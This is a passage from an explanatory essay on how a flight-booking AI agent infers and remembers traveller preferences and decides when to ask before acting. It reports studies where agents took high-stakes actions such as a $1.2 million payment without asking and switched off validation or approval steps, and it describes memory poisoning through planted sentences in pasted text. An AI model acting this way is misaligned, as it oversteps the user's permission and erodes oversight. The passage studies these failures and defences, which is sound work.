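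For example, suppose one traveller has estimated weights of −0.025 per dollar and −2.5 per stop, and another has −0.0125 and −1.25. The second may choose more carelessly, or may care half as much about both money and stops. Either way, w is $100 for both travellers, because it is the weight on a stop divided by the weight on a dollar, and the noise parameter cancels out. The agent should buy either of them a direct flight if it costs less than $100 extra.

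The ambiguity causes more trouble when a company compares its customers. Some models are meant to separate differences in noise from differences in taste. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) show that these models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions. A booking site therefore could not use one to tell which customers are indecisive. Separating noise from taste takes evidence from outside the choices, such as answers to other questions.

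Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. Computer scientists usually treat it as imperfect decision-making, but as Rawat and Rust explain, economists often assume that the person sees things the researcher doesn't, so a choice that looks random may have been the best one. The formula is the same under both views, but what the agent should do can differ. If the Boston traveller's w is $150 and he refused a direct flight at $120 extra by mistake, an agent that bought it for him would have left him $30 better off. If he refused it because he wanted to meet a friend at the connecting airport, the same purchase would have spoiled his plan.

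### Preferences and errors of reasoning

The logit assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner, which turns those preferences into behaviour and includes all biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

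Their first result is that every reward function fits. For any preferences one cares to name, there is some planner, however strange, that turns them into exactly the behaviour observed. Three explanations of a traveller who always books direct flights illustrate the point:

| Explanation | Next booking | What would serve him best |
|---|---|---|
| He dislikes stops and chooses well | Direct | Direct |
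| He likes stops and always picks what he likes least | Direct | One-stop |
| He has no preferences and books direct flights by reflex | Direct | Any flight |

Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what he would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, an agent that tries to serve him can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

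Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help either:

1. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour.
2. The absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. They consist of the behaviour plus a line or two of code, such as "he wants whatever he does".
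3. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. A sensible account of the traveller is therefore about as simple as one in which he wants the opposite and always fails to get it.
4. The sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of each of his biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details.

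The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the argument holds only for languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Its fourth step is a conjecture supported by examples. The result also concerns only what behaviour can establish by itself. In practice nobody believes that travellers always pick the flight they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about each other that they didn't learn from observation.

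A booking agent also needs assumptions about how choices relate to preferences. The logit model assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer, which rules out a traveller who always does the opposite. But it allows only for random errors, and many errors are systematic. Suppose a traveller never notices baggage fees. He keeps booking a $180 fare and paying $70 for his suitcase, although a $220 fare on another airline includes it. An agent that assumes his errors are random will become more and more convinced that he dislikes the second airline.

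A more flexible approach is to list the errors people might make and estimate them together with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for choices made by language models rather than people. The joint model generally predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal decisions based on the intended preferences, and it also did better than models that fitted only the preferences or only the errors. This shows that the joint approach can work for language models when the list of errors is about right, but better prediction can't prove that the model separated preferences from errors correctly.

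*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how wrong the field's standard models of behaviour can be before the preferences inferred with them become unreliable. It also shows how much ambiguity each model leaves when its assumptions hold.

An agent can also base its assumptions on what people say about their own mistakes. If the traveller says he regrets paying for the suitcase, the agent can stop treating those bookings as evidence that he dislikes the other airline. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements are unstable too, and can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

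### Predicting a booking and serving the traveller

Most of this hardly matters for predicting the next booking. All three explanations in the table predict a direct flight, and an agent could predict one without any theory of what the traveller wants. Rawat and Rust describe the same division in economics. Models that only summarise behaviour can forecast the effects of changes like those already in the data, but researchers need to infer preferences to judge whether people will be better off or to forecast something with no close precedent.

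Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, had been among the highest in the world for so long that the data contained little variation in the tax to learn from. Economists estimated what Danish car owners wanted and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. A booking agent faces the same lack of variation on a smaller scale when a night train opens on a route the traveller has always flown.

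The difference also matters on familiar routes. An agent that copies the traveller's habits will keep buying the $180 fare with the $70 baggage fee, and he will overpay by $30 each time. To do better, the agent has to assume that he would rather not pay baggage fees. That assumption is safe, and he can check it in seconds if the agent shows him both totals. It would be much riskier to decide that his preference for direct flights is a mistake and start booking him connections.

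An accurate forecast of a traveller's choice can be used against the traveller. Mottini and Acuna-Agost point out that an airline that knows which flight a customer is most likely to choose can raise that flight's price slightly. The traveller's agent could use the same forecast to serve the traveller.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem in their investment experiments by simulating customers who never made mistakes. For such customers, the recommendation that best fits their past choices is also the best one for them, which may not be true of real travellers.

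### Preferences formed while choosing

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question or making a choice. In experiments that began around 1970, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If people can rank options differently when they choose than when they set a price, an agent that asks "how much would you pay to avoid a stop?" may get a sincere answer that conflicts with the person's bookings.

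Such a disagreement doesn't by itself prove that the preference changed. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out which gaps between choices and valuations could arise from noise alone, in people whose preferences are stable. Assuming only that each person's noise is symmetric, a wide range of results is compatible with stable preferences. The range narrows if the noise is also assumed to be unrelated to what people prefer. Experimental results count against stable preferences only if they fall outside the range.

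People can also change their minds when they think again. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Slovic and Amos Tversky presented a well-known puzzle about risky choices and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their answers, contradicting their earlier view of what was rational. Even people who have just rated their preferences may not follow them. The 500 volunteers picked the flight that best matched their ratings only 60 per cent of the time.

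The list of flights can change what people choose. Under the logit, adding a third flight doesn't alter the odds between the first two. But *PCMC-Net* (2019), which proposes a more flexible model, notes that airline choices often show attraction effects, in which a new option makes a similar but better one more popular. A traveller might prefer a one-stop flight at $200 to a direct one at $280, then switch to the direct flight when the site also lists another direct flight at $330. An agent using the logit would infer a higher w from this switch, and might pay too much for a direct flight next time, when the $330 flight isn't listed.

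An agent that presents the options has the same influence, even unintentionally. If it always lists direct flights first, some of the traveller's apparent preference for them will come from the layout. Varying the order now and then would help the agent distinguish his preference from the effect of the order. It would also help to treat an estimate of w as less certain when the new list looks very different from the ones he chose from before.

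### How well models predict real bookings

Data from travel companies show how well a model can predict people's choices when given the options. In the newest results, Huang and colleagues' system, which also uses each traveller's history, reached an AUC of 0.788 on flight data from Fliggy, where guessing would score 0.5. Ranking the cheapest flights first scored 0.636, and ranking the shortest first scored 0.683. Mottini and Acuna-Agost's neural network, which uses no personal history, scored 0.746. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the gap of 0.042 does not isolate the effect of using a traveller's history.

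In a ten-day trial with 2 million Fliggy users in July 2025, the share of users who booked was on average 11.1 per cent higher with the new system than when the cheapest flights were listed first. More people found a flight they were willing to buy, but the trial doesn't show whether it was the one that suited them best.

A stricter test is to predict the exact flight a person booked. Amadeus researchers have tested models on 33,951 real bookings on European routes. They reconstructed the flights each traveller could choose from by matching the booking to search results from around the same time. The match is imperfect because the records aren't directly linked and their times differ. Each search returned up to 50 flights, and the models had no information about the traveller's past.

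| Method | First guess correct | Booked flight in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Avranas and colleagues | 30.0% | 70.8% |
| Neural network, Mottini and Acuna-Agost | 25.3% | 66.3% |
| Decision trees, Mottini and Acuna-Agost | 23.1% | 61.7% |
| Logit, Mottini and Acuna-Agost | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| Always the cheapest flight | 16.4% | not applicable |

The Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, was therefore wrong about seven times in ten. The two teams divided the bookings differently for testing, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the best first-guess accuracy rose by only about 5 points in seven years, which suggests that better algorithms alone will not eliminate these errors.

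Avranas and colleagues give several reasons for the low figure. A typical search has more than 30 options, so a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time. Two people who make the same search may have different appointments, and the model has no information about either person. Many flights are also nearly identical, and some differ only in the airline named on the ticket. Confusing two of those would do the traveller no harm, while booking him a connection he hates might be as bad for him as losing $150, but each counts as one wrong guess in the accuracy figures.

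## How stored history is turned into a preference

A booking agent has to build a table of past flights and choices from its own memory, whereas a model that predicts bookings starts with one. Months can pass between a choice and the next request that depends on it. In that time the agent may shorten, reword or lose track of the record, which can change what it appears to show about the traveller.

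Suppose the Boston traveller made his first booking through the agent. He had a client meeting to reach, and the agent offered a one-stop flight at $220 and a direct one at $300. He replied, "Take the direct one, I have to be there by noon." Three months later, he asks the same agent for a flight to Denver for a weekend's skiing. The old record can reach the new task in four stages:

1. The agent logs the booking, including the conversation, both fares and the ticket he chose.
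2. When the Denver request arrives, it searches the log for anything relevant.
3. It summarises what it finds in a note, such as "prefers direct flights".
4. It puts the note beside the request in the language model's prompt, and the model picks a flight.

Many agents write the note as soon as a conversation ends, and later search or load only their notes. This note leaves out the meeting, the deadline and the $80. Without the price gap, the agent can't update its probabilities for w, so it may pay $200 to avoid a stop on a trip where the user has all day.

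Searching the stored history can also distort the evidence. The traveller later refused to pay $120 extra for a direct flight. If the agent's search for "direct flights" finds the flight he bought but not the one he refused, its probability that w is $150 stays at 66 per cent instead of falling to 41 per cent.

### Logs, retrieved events and notes

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared these forms of memory on 200 simulated users. They built the users from more than a million anonymised social media actions, such as likes and skips, and used GPT-5.5 to write matching chats and calendars. One user's history is about 400,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) long. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores out of 100.

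| Form of memory | Tokens used per request | All tasks | Personalised answers | Finding a half-remembered item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log in the prompt | 417,000 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Agent searches the log files | 132,000 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| Short facts retrieved by similarity | 3,600 | 48.8 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Written notes | 5,300 | 49.4 | 57.7 | 6.2 |

Notes worked best for personalised answers but were nearly useless for finding one particular item. An agent needs such items to estimate w, because it has to know the fares on each occasion. When a preference had expired, GPT-5.5 followed it 51.4 per cent of the time with retrieved facts, compared with 25.7 per cent with notes. A question about holidays can retrieve a fact about last spring's cruise plans because the two are close in meaning, even if the plans no longer stand.

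Notes can also lose detail as the model updates them. The model added, edited, merged and removed lines as new activity came in, and each update dropped or reworded about 14 per cent of them. If every line were equally likely to change, only about one in five would keep its wording after ten updates. Most of the meaning survived, with 83 per cent of the ideas still present at the end under a limit of 4,096 tokens and 91 per cent under twice that limit. But an update could shorten "paid $80 extra to reach a noon meeting" to "prefers direct flights", and the two could still count as the same idea.

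The full log loses nothing, but it takes a lot of compute to process, and the model may overlook the relevant part. Jiang and colleagues traced 18 per cent of the full-log failures to evidence the model had missed in the prompt. Older and smaller models are much worse at using what is in the log. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations in which the user stated a preference, talked about other things for ten turns, and then made a request that the preference should affect. The model followed the preference 3.3 per cent of the time when the whole conversation was in its prompt.

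Leto, the paper's own system, combines these forms of stored history. It keeps every conversation and extracts short facts, which it uses only to find the passages they came from, so the agent reads the user's original words with their qualifications. Leto also writes a brief user profile that goes into every prompt, because people seldom repeat a standing preference when they ask for something. A wheelchair user who asks for a hotel near a conference may not mention the wheelchair, so a search based on the request could miss it. With Leto, GPT-4o-mini followed users' preferences 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 13.1 per cent when it retrieved passages of the raw conversation by similarity.

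Chen and Paracha justify keeping everything on the grounds that useless information only takes up storage, while discarding a useful detail harms every later request that depends on it. For a booking agent, the same design would use "took a direct flight for a work trip" as the key to a full record of both fares. Code could then recompute w from these records, leaving out purchases the agent had made itself. Twelve bookings fit easily into a prompt, so the agent needs notes and searches mainly for the conversations around them.

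### Searching a history for evidence

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiling to Synthesis*, describe a more thorough search method called IBA-Agent. For the Denver request, it would work like this:

1. The agent searches the history with the request itself. A language model then writes five more queries, about the user's tone, preferred formats, trade-offs, complaints and habits. For a flight, these might include "paid more to save time" and "unhappy with a layover".
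2. An embedding model turns each query and each stored passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The agent retrieves the passages closest to each query.
3. It removes duplicates, so that one repeated passage doesn't crowd out the rest.
4. A language model scores each passage from 0 to 10 for how clearly it reveals a preference, and the agent keeps those that score at least 5. Explicit feedback such as "never send me through Chicago in winter" counts for more than a pattern in behaviour.
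5. The model extracts preferences from these passages and decides how each should affect the task. Chicago might become a constraint, and a morning departure a priority.
6. The agent fills in the details of the booking accordingly.

The extra queries are valuable because a plain search for "flight to Denver" would probably never find the complaint about Chicago. The cut-off in the fourth step is riskier. A single ticket is weak evidence about w and might score 3, yet twelve such tickets could together be enough to determine it. An agent that estimates w should therefore take all the bookings from its log and use this kind of search for remarks and complaints.

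The test used 400 fictional people whose histories contained, on average, one relevant exchange in every hundred turns. AI judges scored each result by the share of hidden requirements it met. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, removing the retrieval steps lowered the overall score from 78.8 to 70.5, and the score for transport tasks from 78.0 to 65.1. Removing the fifth step's extraction and planning lowered the overall score by only 2.5 points.

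Finding the evidence is also the main difficulty in earlier tests of agent memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these tests and found that the system failed to retrieve the necessary evidence and answered wrongly in 47 to 66 per cent of cases. It retrieved the evidence but still answered wrongly in only 6 to 14 per cent. But most of those tests use questions that the retrieved memory answers directly, so they hardly measure whether an agent can tell when a memory doesn't apply.

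Applying a preference is harder than recalling it. All the models that Song and colleagues compared on this point were better at recalling a user's preference when asked than at acting on it. In their example, a user who likes spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out. An agent may recall the operation when asked but still order a spicy dinner.

### The conditions attached to a preference

The note about direct flights is wrong because it covers more trips than the booking did. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, give a formal account of this error. Let H be the history from which the agent learned something, and m the memory it kept. Three sets of situations then matter:

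- sc(H), where the lesson of the history really holds
- sc(m), which the memory covers as written
- sc_π(m), where the agent, called π, acts on the memory

An agent overgeneralises when it writes a note that covers situations (sc(m)) outside those covered by the history (sc(H)). In the example, the history covers only trips with a deadline on arrival, but the note "prefers direct flights" covers every trip. An agent that pays $200 extra for a direct flight to a ski trip is following the note correctly, because the error was made when the note was written.

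An agent overgeneralises in reading if it acts in a situation outside both sc(H) and sc(m). Suppose the note had been "took the direct flight at $80 extra to reach a noon meeting". The agent could still conclude that the user generally dislikes stops and buy the same expensive ticket to Denver. The note was already correct, so improving it would not have prevented this.

Suppose an action is right only in the situation c₀ where the agent learned it, and the agent follows its notes to the letter. If its note leaves out that condition, the agent acts wrongly in every other situation x, so its error rate rises from zero with the full note to P(x ≠ c₀). For example, if the action is right only on trips with a deadline, and two in five of the user's trips have one, the agent acts wrongly on the other three.

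To see how often agents make these errors, Liang and colleagues had several models carry out 20 small coding tasks, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user dismissed the request with a remark like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the task and wrote a note for future sessions. In one note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

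A language model then compared 599 such notes with the original instructions, on a five-level scale from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93 per cent of the notes broader than the instruction, by two levels on average.

In new sessions, the agents faced 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In one, the agent had to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unfamiliar account. An agent counted as acting unsafely if it went ahead without asking the user or running an available check that would have revealed the problem. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1 per cent of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so 66 to 81 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 35 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task.

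The researchers also gave the agents the raw transcript of the chore instead of the note. This reduced the problem, but unsafe actions still rose to between 10 and 60 per cent. A transcript can't overstate what the user said, so the rise must come from how the agents read it. In tasks where the agent applied a list of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions reached about 83 per cent with either the note or the transcript.

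The table shows the share of unsafe actions in the 100 everyday tasks where the agent should have asked the user. These tasks are the most similar to booking a flight.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
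| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Newer models did better, and Fable 5 nearly avoided the error, though its error rate still rose when a note was present. Because the tasks were designed to provoke the error, the figures show that it can happen but not how common it is in ordinary use. A traveller who says "no need to check with me" about a seat could later find that the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket without asking.

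When the user said only "you should prioritize speed here", without mentioning confirmation, the models recorded speed as a lasting goal in 77 to 99 per cent of their notes. Sonnet 4.6 then skipped safety checks in more than half of the high-stakes tasks.

Checking the notes for overbroad wording is not enough to prevent such errors. Notes in the narrower half of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest ones. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with a record of the task, the occasion and who gave the permission, and training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence instead of instructions when the stakes are high.

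### When a preference changes

A preference can also go out of date. Suppose a traveller chose the window seat on 20 flights, then changed her mind and chose the aisle on the next five. An agent that counts every booking equally would estimate an 80 per cent chance that she wants the window, and book the wrong seat.

The usual remedy is a forgetting weight. If each booking counts 0.7 times as much as the one after it, the latest has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.7, the one before that 0.49, and so on. The share for the aisle is then

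(1 + 0.7 + … + 0.7⁴) / (1 + 0.7 + … + 0.7²⁴) = 2.77 / 3.33 = 83%

The agent now books the aisle. But forgetting old bookings this quickly also makes it overreact to accidents, such as two full flights where the only seats left may have been on the aisle. The table shows the share the agent would give the aisle after 25 bookings, depending on how many of the latest were aisle seats.

| Weight of each booking relative to the next | Last five on the aisle | Last two on the aisle | Last one on the aisle |
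|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 75% | 50% |

If each booking counts 0.7 times as much as the one after it, two accidental bookings at the end of the record outweigh the 23 deliberate ones before them. The weights can never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 bookings, so even an agent with a hundred bookings on record has only about three bookings' worth of evidence, which is too little to estimate a value like w.

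Forgetting also makes the order of the bookings matter. The agent can apply the weights to its estimate of w by raising the likelihood of each older booking to the power of its weight. For the Boston traveller, who paid $80 to avoid a stop and then refused to pay $120, forgetting lowers the average w from $83 to $70. If he had refused first and paid later, forgetting would have raised it to $92. Giving recent bookings more weight is reasonable if his taste is changing, but it adds error if it isn't.

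Most tastes don't change quickly. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests on social media over 30 days and found that 77 per cent kept drawing new activity, 13 per cent faded, 8 per cent were emerging and 1 per cent were short bursts. A month is short, and travel habits may change at a different rate, but the results are evidence against making an agent forget all interests at the same fast rate.

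The system in *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) instead uses three decay rates. It assigns each preference a rate γ based on how long the preference is likely to last, and multiplies its confidence in that preference by exp(−γt) after t days without new support.

| Kind of preference | Daily rate γ | Weight left after 9 days | Weight left after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.01 | 91% | 55% |
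| Tied to a context, such as work | 0.1 | 41% | 0.2% |
| Passing | 0.5 | 1% | 0% |

When the researchers let the system learn the rates, the rates drifted towards a single value and the system followed fewer real changes. The rates the researchers chose suit an assistant in daily use, but an agent that used them for someone who flies every two months would forget almost everything about his work trips before the next one. A booking agent should use slower rates or count bookings instead of days.

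An apparent change in preference may also be a difference between kinds of trip. If all five aisle seats were on work trips, discarding the window preference would be a mistake. In simulated conversations where preferences switched with the context, CAPTURE limited the preference to its context 71 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a system that replaced old preferences with new ones.

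### Real changes and false ones

Text that looks like a new preference may not come from the user. Suppose the traveller pastes an airline's newsletter into the conversation to ask about a fare, and it contains the sentence "I now always fly direct, whatever the price". An agent that stores this as his preference has let the airline change what it remembers about him. Security researchers call deliberate attempts to alter an agent's memory in this way memory poisoning.

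Many systems judge a new claim by two clues: how long it is since anything last supported the old preference, and whether the claim arrived from the user or from somewhere else, such as a web page. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these:

share of false claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how much the distribution of the two clues differs between real changes and false claims when the attacker imitates real changes as closely as possible. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A rule must treat two claims with the same clues alike, so its acceptance rates for real and false claims can differ by at most δ. If δ is 0.3, a rule that rejects only 10 per cent of real changes accepts at least 60 per cent of false claims.

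The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use other evidence. The paper also proves that, against an attacker whose method is fixed, using the full history never increases the lowest achievable error. The history reduces that error if, among claims with the same clues, it sometimes favours a real change and sometimes a false one. For example, a traveller who has refused every expensive direct flight for two years probably didn't write the sentence in the newsletter. Asking him can lower the error further, because his answer is new information.

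CAPTURE was tested against simpler rules on 480 simulated conversations. Some contained real changes of preference, some contained planted claims, and some contained harmless remarks such as sarcasm or typing errors.

| Rule | Real changes followed | Harmless remarks taken for changes | Planted claims that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust whatever is most recent | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Trust only what comes from the user | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
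| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

Trusting recent claims therefore causes errors even without an attacker, since the agent rewrites its memory after two in five of the harmless remarks. CAPTURE's lead is partly due to training on conversations from the same generator. Another model trained with the same labels came close, following 82.1 per cent of real changes and accepting 15.9 per cent of planted claims. When attackers tailored their claims to CAPTURE, their success rate rose to 24.7 per cent, about the same as against the rule that trusts only the user.

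### True preferences in the wrong place

A preference may be current and correctly recorded but irrelevant to the task. Retrieval by similarity makes an agent likely to use it anyway, because a memory can resemble a request without being a good reason to change the answer. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured three forms of this mistake, using truthful memories from users with no bad intent. The table gives failure rates across four memory systems.

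| Failure | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from an unrelated part of life affects the answer | 2% | 30–38% | 19–26% |
| Agent agrees with the user's beliefs instead of the facts | 8–9% | 36–44% | 37–42% |
| The same, without memory | 3% | 20% | 20% |
| Personal trait changes a safety setting in a tool | 37–49% | 83–97% | 77–91% |
| The same, without memory | 29% | 46% | 23% |

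The changes to safety settings matter most for an agent that makes purchases. In these tests, a memory that the user was impatient or liked to save effort could lead the agent to switch off validation or approval steps in a professional task. A booking agent might read "hates waiting around" and choose a 35-minute connection. The models already failed often without memory, so the stored traits account only for the increase. GPT-5.1's low rates in the first two rows show that the problem depends heavily on the model.

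Zhang and colleagues reduced these failures by adding a small filter between the memory store and the language model. For each request, the filter scales down the parts of each memory's embedding that make it look misleadingly similar to the request, then ranks the memories again. In one agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the filter cut the share of answers affected by memories from unrelated parts of life from 27 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The agent's score on a standard memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter had not achieved this simply by blocking useful memories.

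The form of memory also affects how well a model holds back what it knows about a user. Jiang and colleagues gave models ordinary requests from users whose histories included a sensitive event, such as a divorce or an illness. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6 per cent of its answers when it had the full log in its prompt, but in 6.5 per cent when it had notes. In a wider set of tests, GPT-5.5 was instead slightly worse at holding back with notes than with the log. When the two models used each other's notes, Gemini did better than with its own and GPT-5.5 did worse. A company that switches models therefore can't assume that the same memory design will still protect users' privacy.

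An agent that never used its memory would avoid all these errors, but it would also ignore preferences that do apply. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and AI judges can tell the two mistakes apart. In its 403 scenarios, an earlier preference persists, carries over to a related task or no longer applies. Each scenario has one good response and one with a single error.

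On a sample of 100 scenarios, two people recognised 94.4 per cent of the responses that failed to use a relevant preference, while the best AI judge with published results recognised 63.9 per cent. Across the full set, the AI judges mislabelled about a quarter of these failures as excessive use of a preference. The two people caught only 56.3 per cent of the responses that did use a preference excessively. One AI judge caught 70 per cent, but it also objected to 26 per cent of the good responses, compared with 5.5 per cent for the people.

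Pointing the AI judges to the relevant parts of the history raised the share of errors they recognised by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points. The judges had the evidence but misjudged how much it should count. The studies by Song and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues also relied on AI judges, so their scores probably contain some of the same error, although Song's judges had the easier task of checking a specific requirement. A traveller may find it especially hard to notice when an agent relies too much on his history. If the agent leaves out a cheap one-stop flight because of an old note, he sees only a direct flight and has no reason to suspect that the note played a part.

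## When to ask and when to act

Even with a complete and well-kept history, an agent will often be unsure which flight the user wants. It can act on its best guess or ask first. In the Boston example, the traveller's two bookings left a 17 per cent probability that w is $0, and 41 per cent each for $50 and $150. He now requests another flight, and the direct one costs $90 more than the one-stop.

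### What an answer is worth

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, measured the worth of information by how much better a person can expect to decide with it than without it. An agent that books immediately can expect

V(now) = maxₐ Σ_w P(w) × U(w, a)

where a is one of the flights. This is the expected utility of the best flight, given what the agent knows now. If it asks a question first, it can choose a different flight for each answer y:

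V(ask) = Σ_y P(y) × maxₐ Σ_w P(w | y) × U(w, a)

The value of information is V(ask) − V(now). The agent should ask if this is more than the question costs the user.

| w | Probability | What he gains from the direct flight | Better flight | What he gains if the agent knows w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | −$90 | One-stop | $0 |
| $50 | 41% | −$40 | One-stop | $0 |
| $150 | 41% | $60 | Direct | $60 |
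| Average | | −$7 | | $25 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it books the one-stop, because the direct flight would leave the traveller $7 worse off on average. Suppose it first asks, "Would you pay $90 more to fly direct?" and he answers truthfully. If he says no, the agent books the one-stop anyway. There is a 41 per cent chance that he says yes, in which case the agent switches to the direct flight, which is worth $60 more to him. The question is therefore worth about $25, and the agent should ask if doing so costs him less than that.

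A different question about the same preference can be worth much less. If the agent asks whether he would pay anything to avoid a stop, a yes leaves $50 and $150 equally likely. The direct flight then gains him only $10 on average, so the question is worth about $8. A question about his favourite seat is worth nothing here if both flights offer the same seats. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can carry one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, but only the answer about relocating is much use to the recruiter.

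The value of information can't be negative if we ignore the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Averaged over all possible answers, the agent's updated probabilities equal its current ones, so a flight chosen now has the same expected utility whether or not the agent asks. Choosing again after each answer can raise that expected utility but can't lower it. The value is zero if no answer would change the booking.

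The proof assumes that the same options remain available after the question. Air fares can change several times in an hour, so the original fares may be gone if the traveller takes all afternoon to reply. A one-in-five chance that both fares rise by $50 in the meantime adds $10 to the cost of asking. The proof also assumes that the agent interprets the answer correctly. If the traveller gives the wrong answer one time in ten and the agent allows for this, the question about the $90 is worth $19 instead of $25.

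The burden a question puts on the user is harder to measure. Half a minute of the traveller's time is worth 25 cents at $30 an hour, but an interruption during a meeting may be far worse for him than losing 25 cents. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and call this a simplification, since measuring the mental effort of answering is an open problem.

### Refunds and corrections

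Suppose the traveller can change the booking afterwards at a cost of $5 in fees and trouble. If the agent books the one-stop without asking, he will change it only if his w is $150, which has a 41 per cent chance of being true. The expected cost of a correction is therefore about $2, so asking first is worthwhile only if the question costs him less than that.

| Cost of changing the booking | Asking first pays if the question costs less than |
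|---|---|
| Nothing | Never pays |
| $5 | $2 |
| $25 | $10 |
| $40 | $17 |
| $60 or more | $25 |

The direct flight is worth $60 to him, so if changing the ticket costs more than that, he keeps the wrong one. The last row therefore applies to any non-refundable fare.

These figures assume he notices the mistake. If the agent tells him only that it has booked a one-stop flight, he may never learn that a direct one was available for $90 more. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he finds out, asking first is worthwhile at any cost up to $13, even though a change still costs only $5. The agent can avoid most of this loss by listing the alternative and its price in the confirmation.

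### Why a fixed confidence threshold falls short

Many agents use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a set level, such as 80 per cent. The next table uses the same probabilities for w and changes only the price of the direct flight. No corrections are possible.

| Extra price of the direct flight | Booking without asking | Chance that this is the better flight | Value of asking |
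|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Direct | 83% | $3 |
| $60 | Direct | 41% | $14 |
| $90 | One-stop | 59% | $25 |
| $145 | One-stop | 59% | $2 |
| $160 | One-stop | 100% | $0 |

The agent is equally confident whether the fare difference is $90 or $145, but asking is worth twelve times as much at $90. If the traveller's w is $150, taking the one-stop loses him $60 when the difference is $90 and only $5 when it is $145. When the difference is $60, the agent should buy the more expensive flight even though the traveller's w is probably $50, because he gains $90 if his w is $150 and loses only $10 if it is $50.

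A threshold also doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. If the traveller buys four tickets for a family that shares his tastes, the question at $90 extra is worth $99, but the agent's confidence is still 59 per cent. In the London example, the agent might be 97 per cent sure that the traveller is flying alone. If adding a seat for her daughter later would cost €400 more, asking is worth €12, but an agent with a threshold of 80 or even 95 per cent would book without asking.

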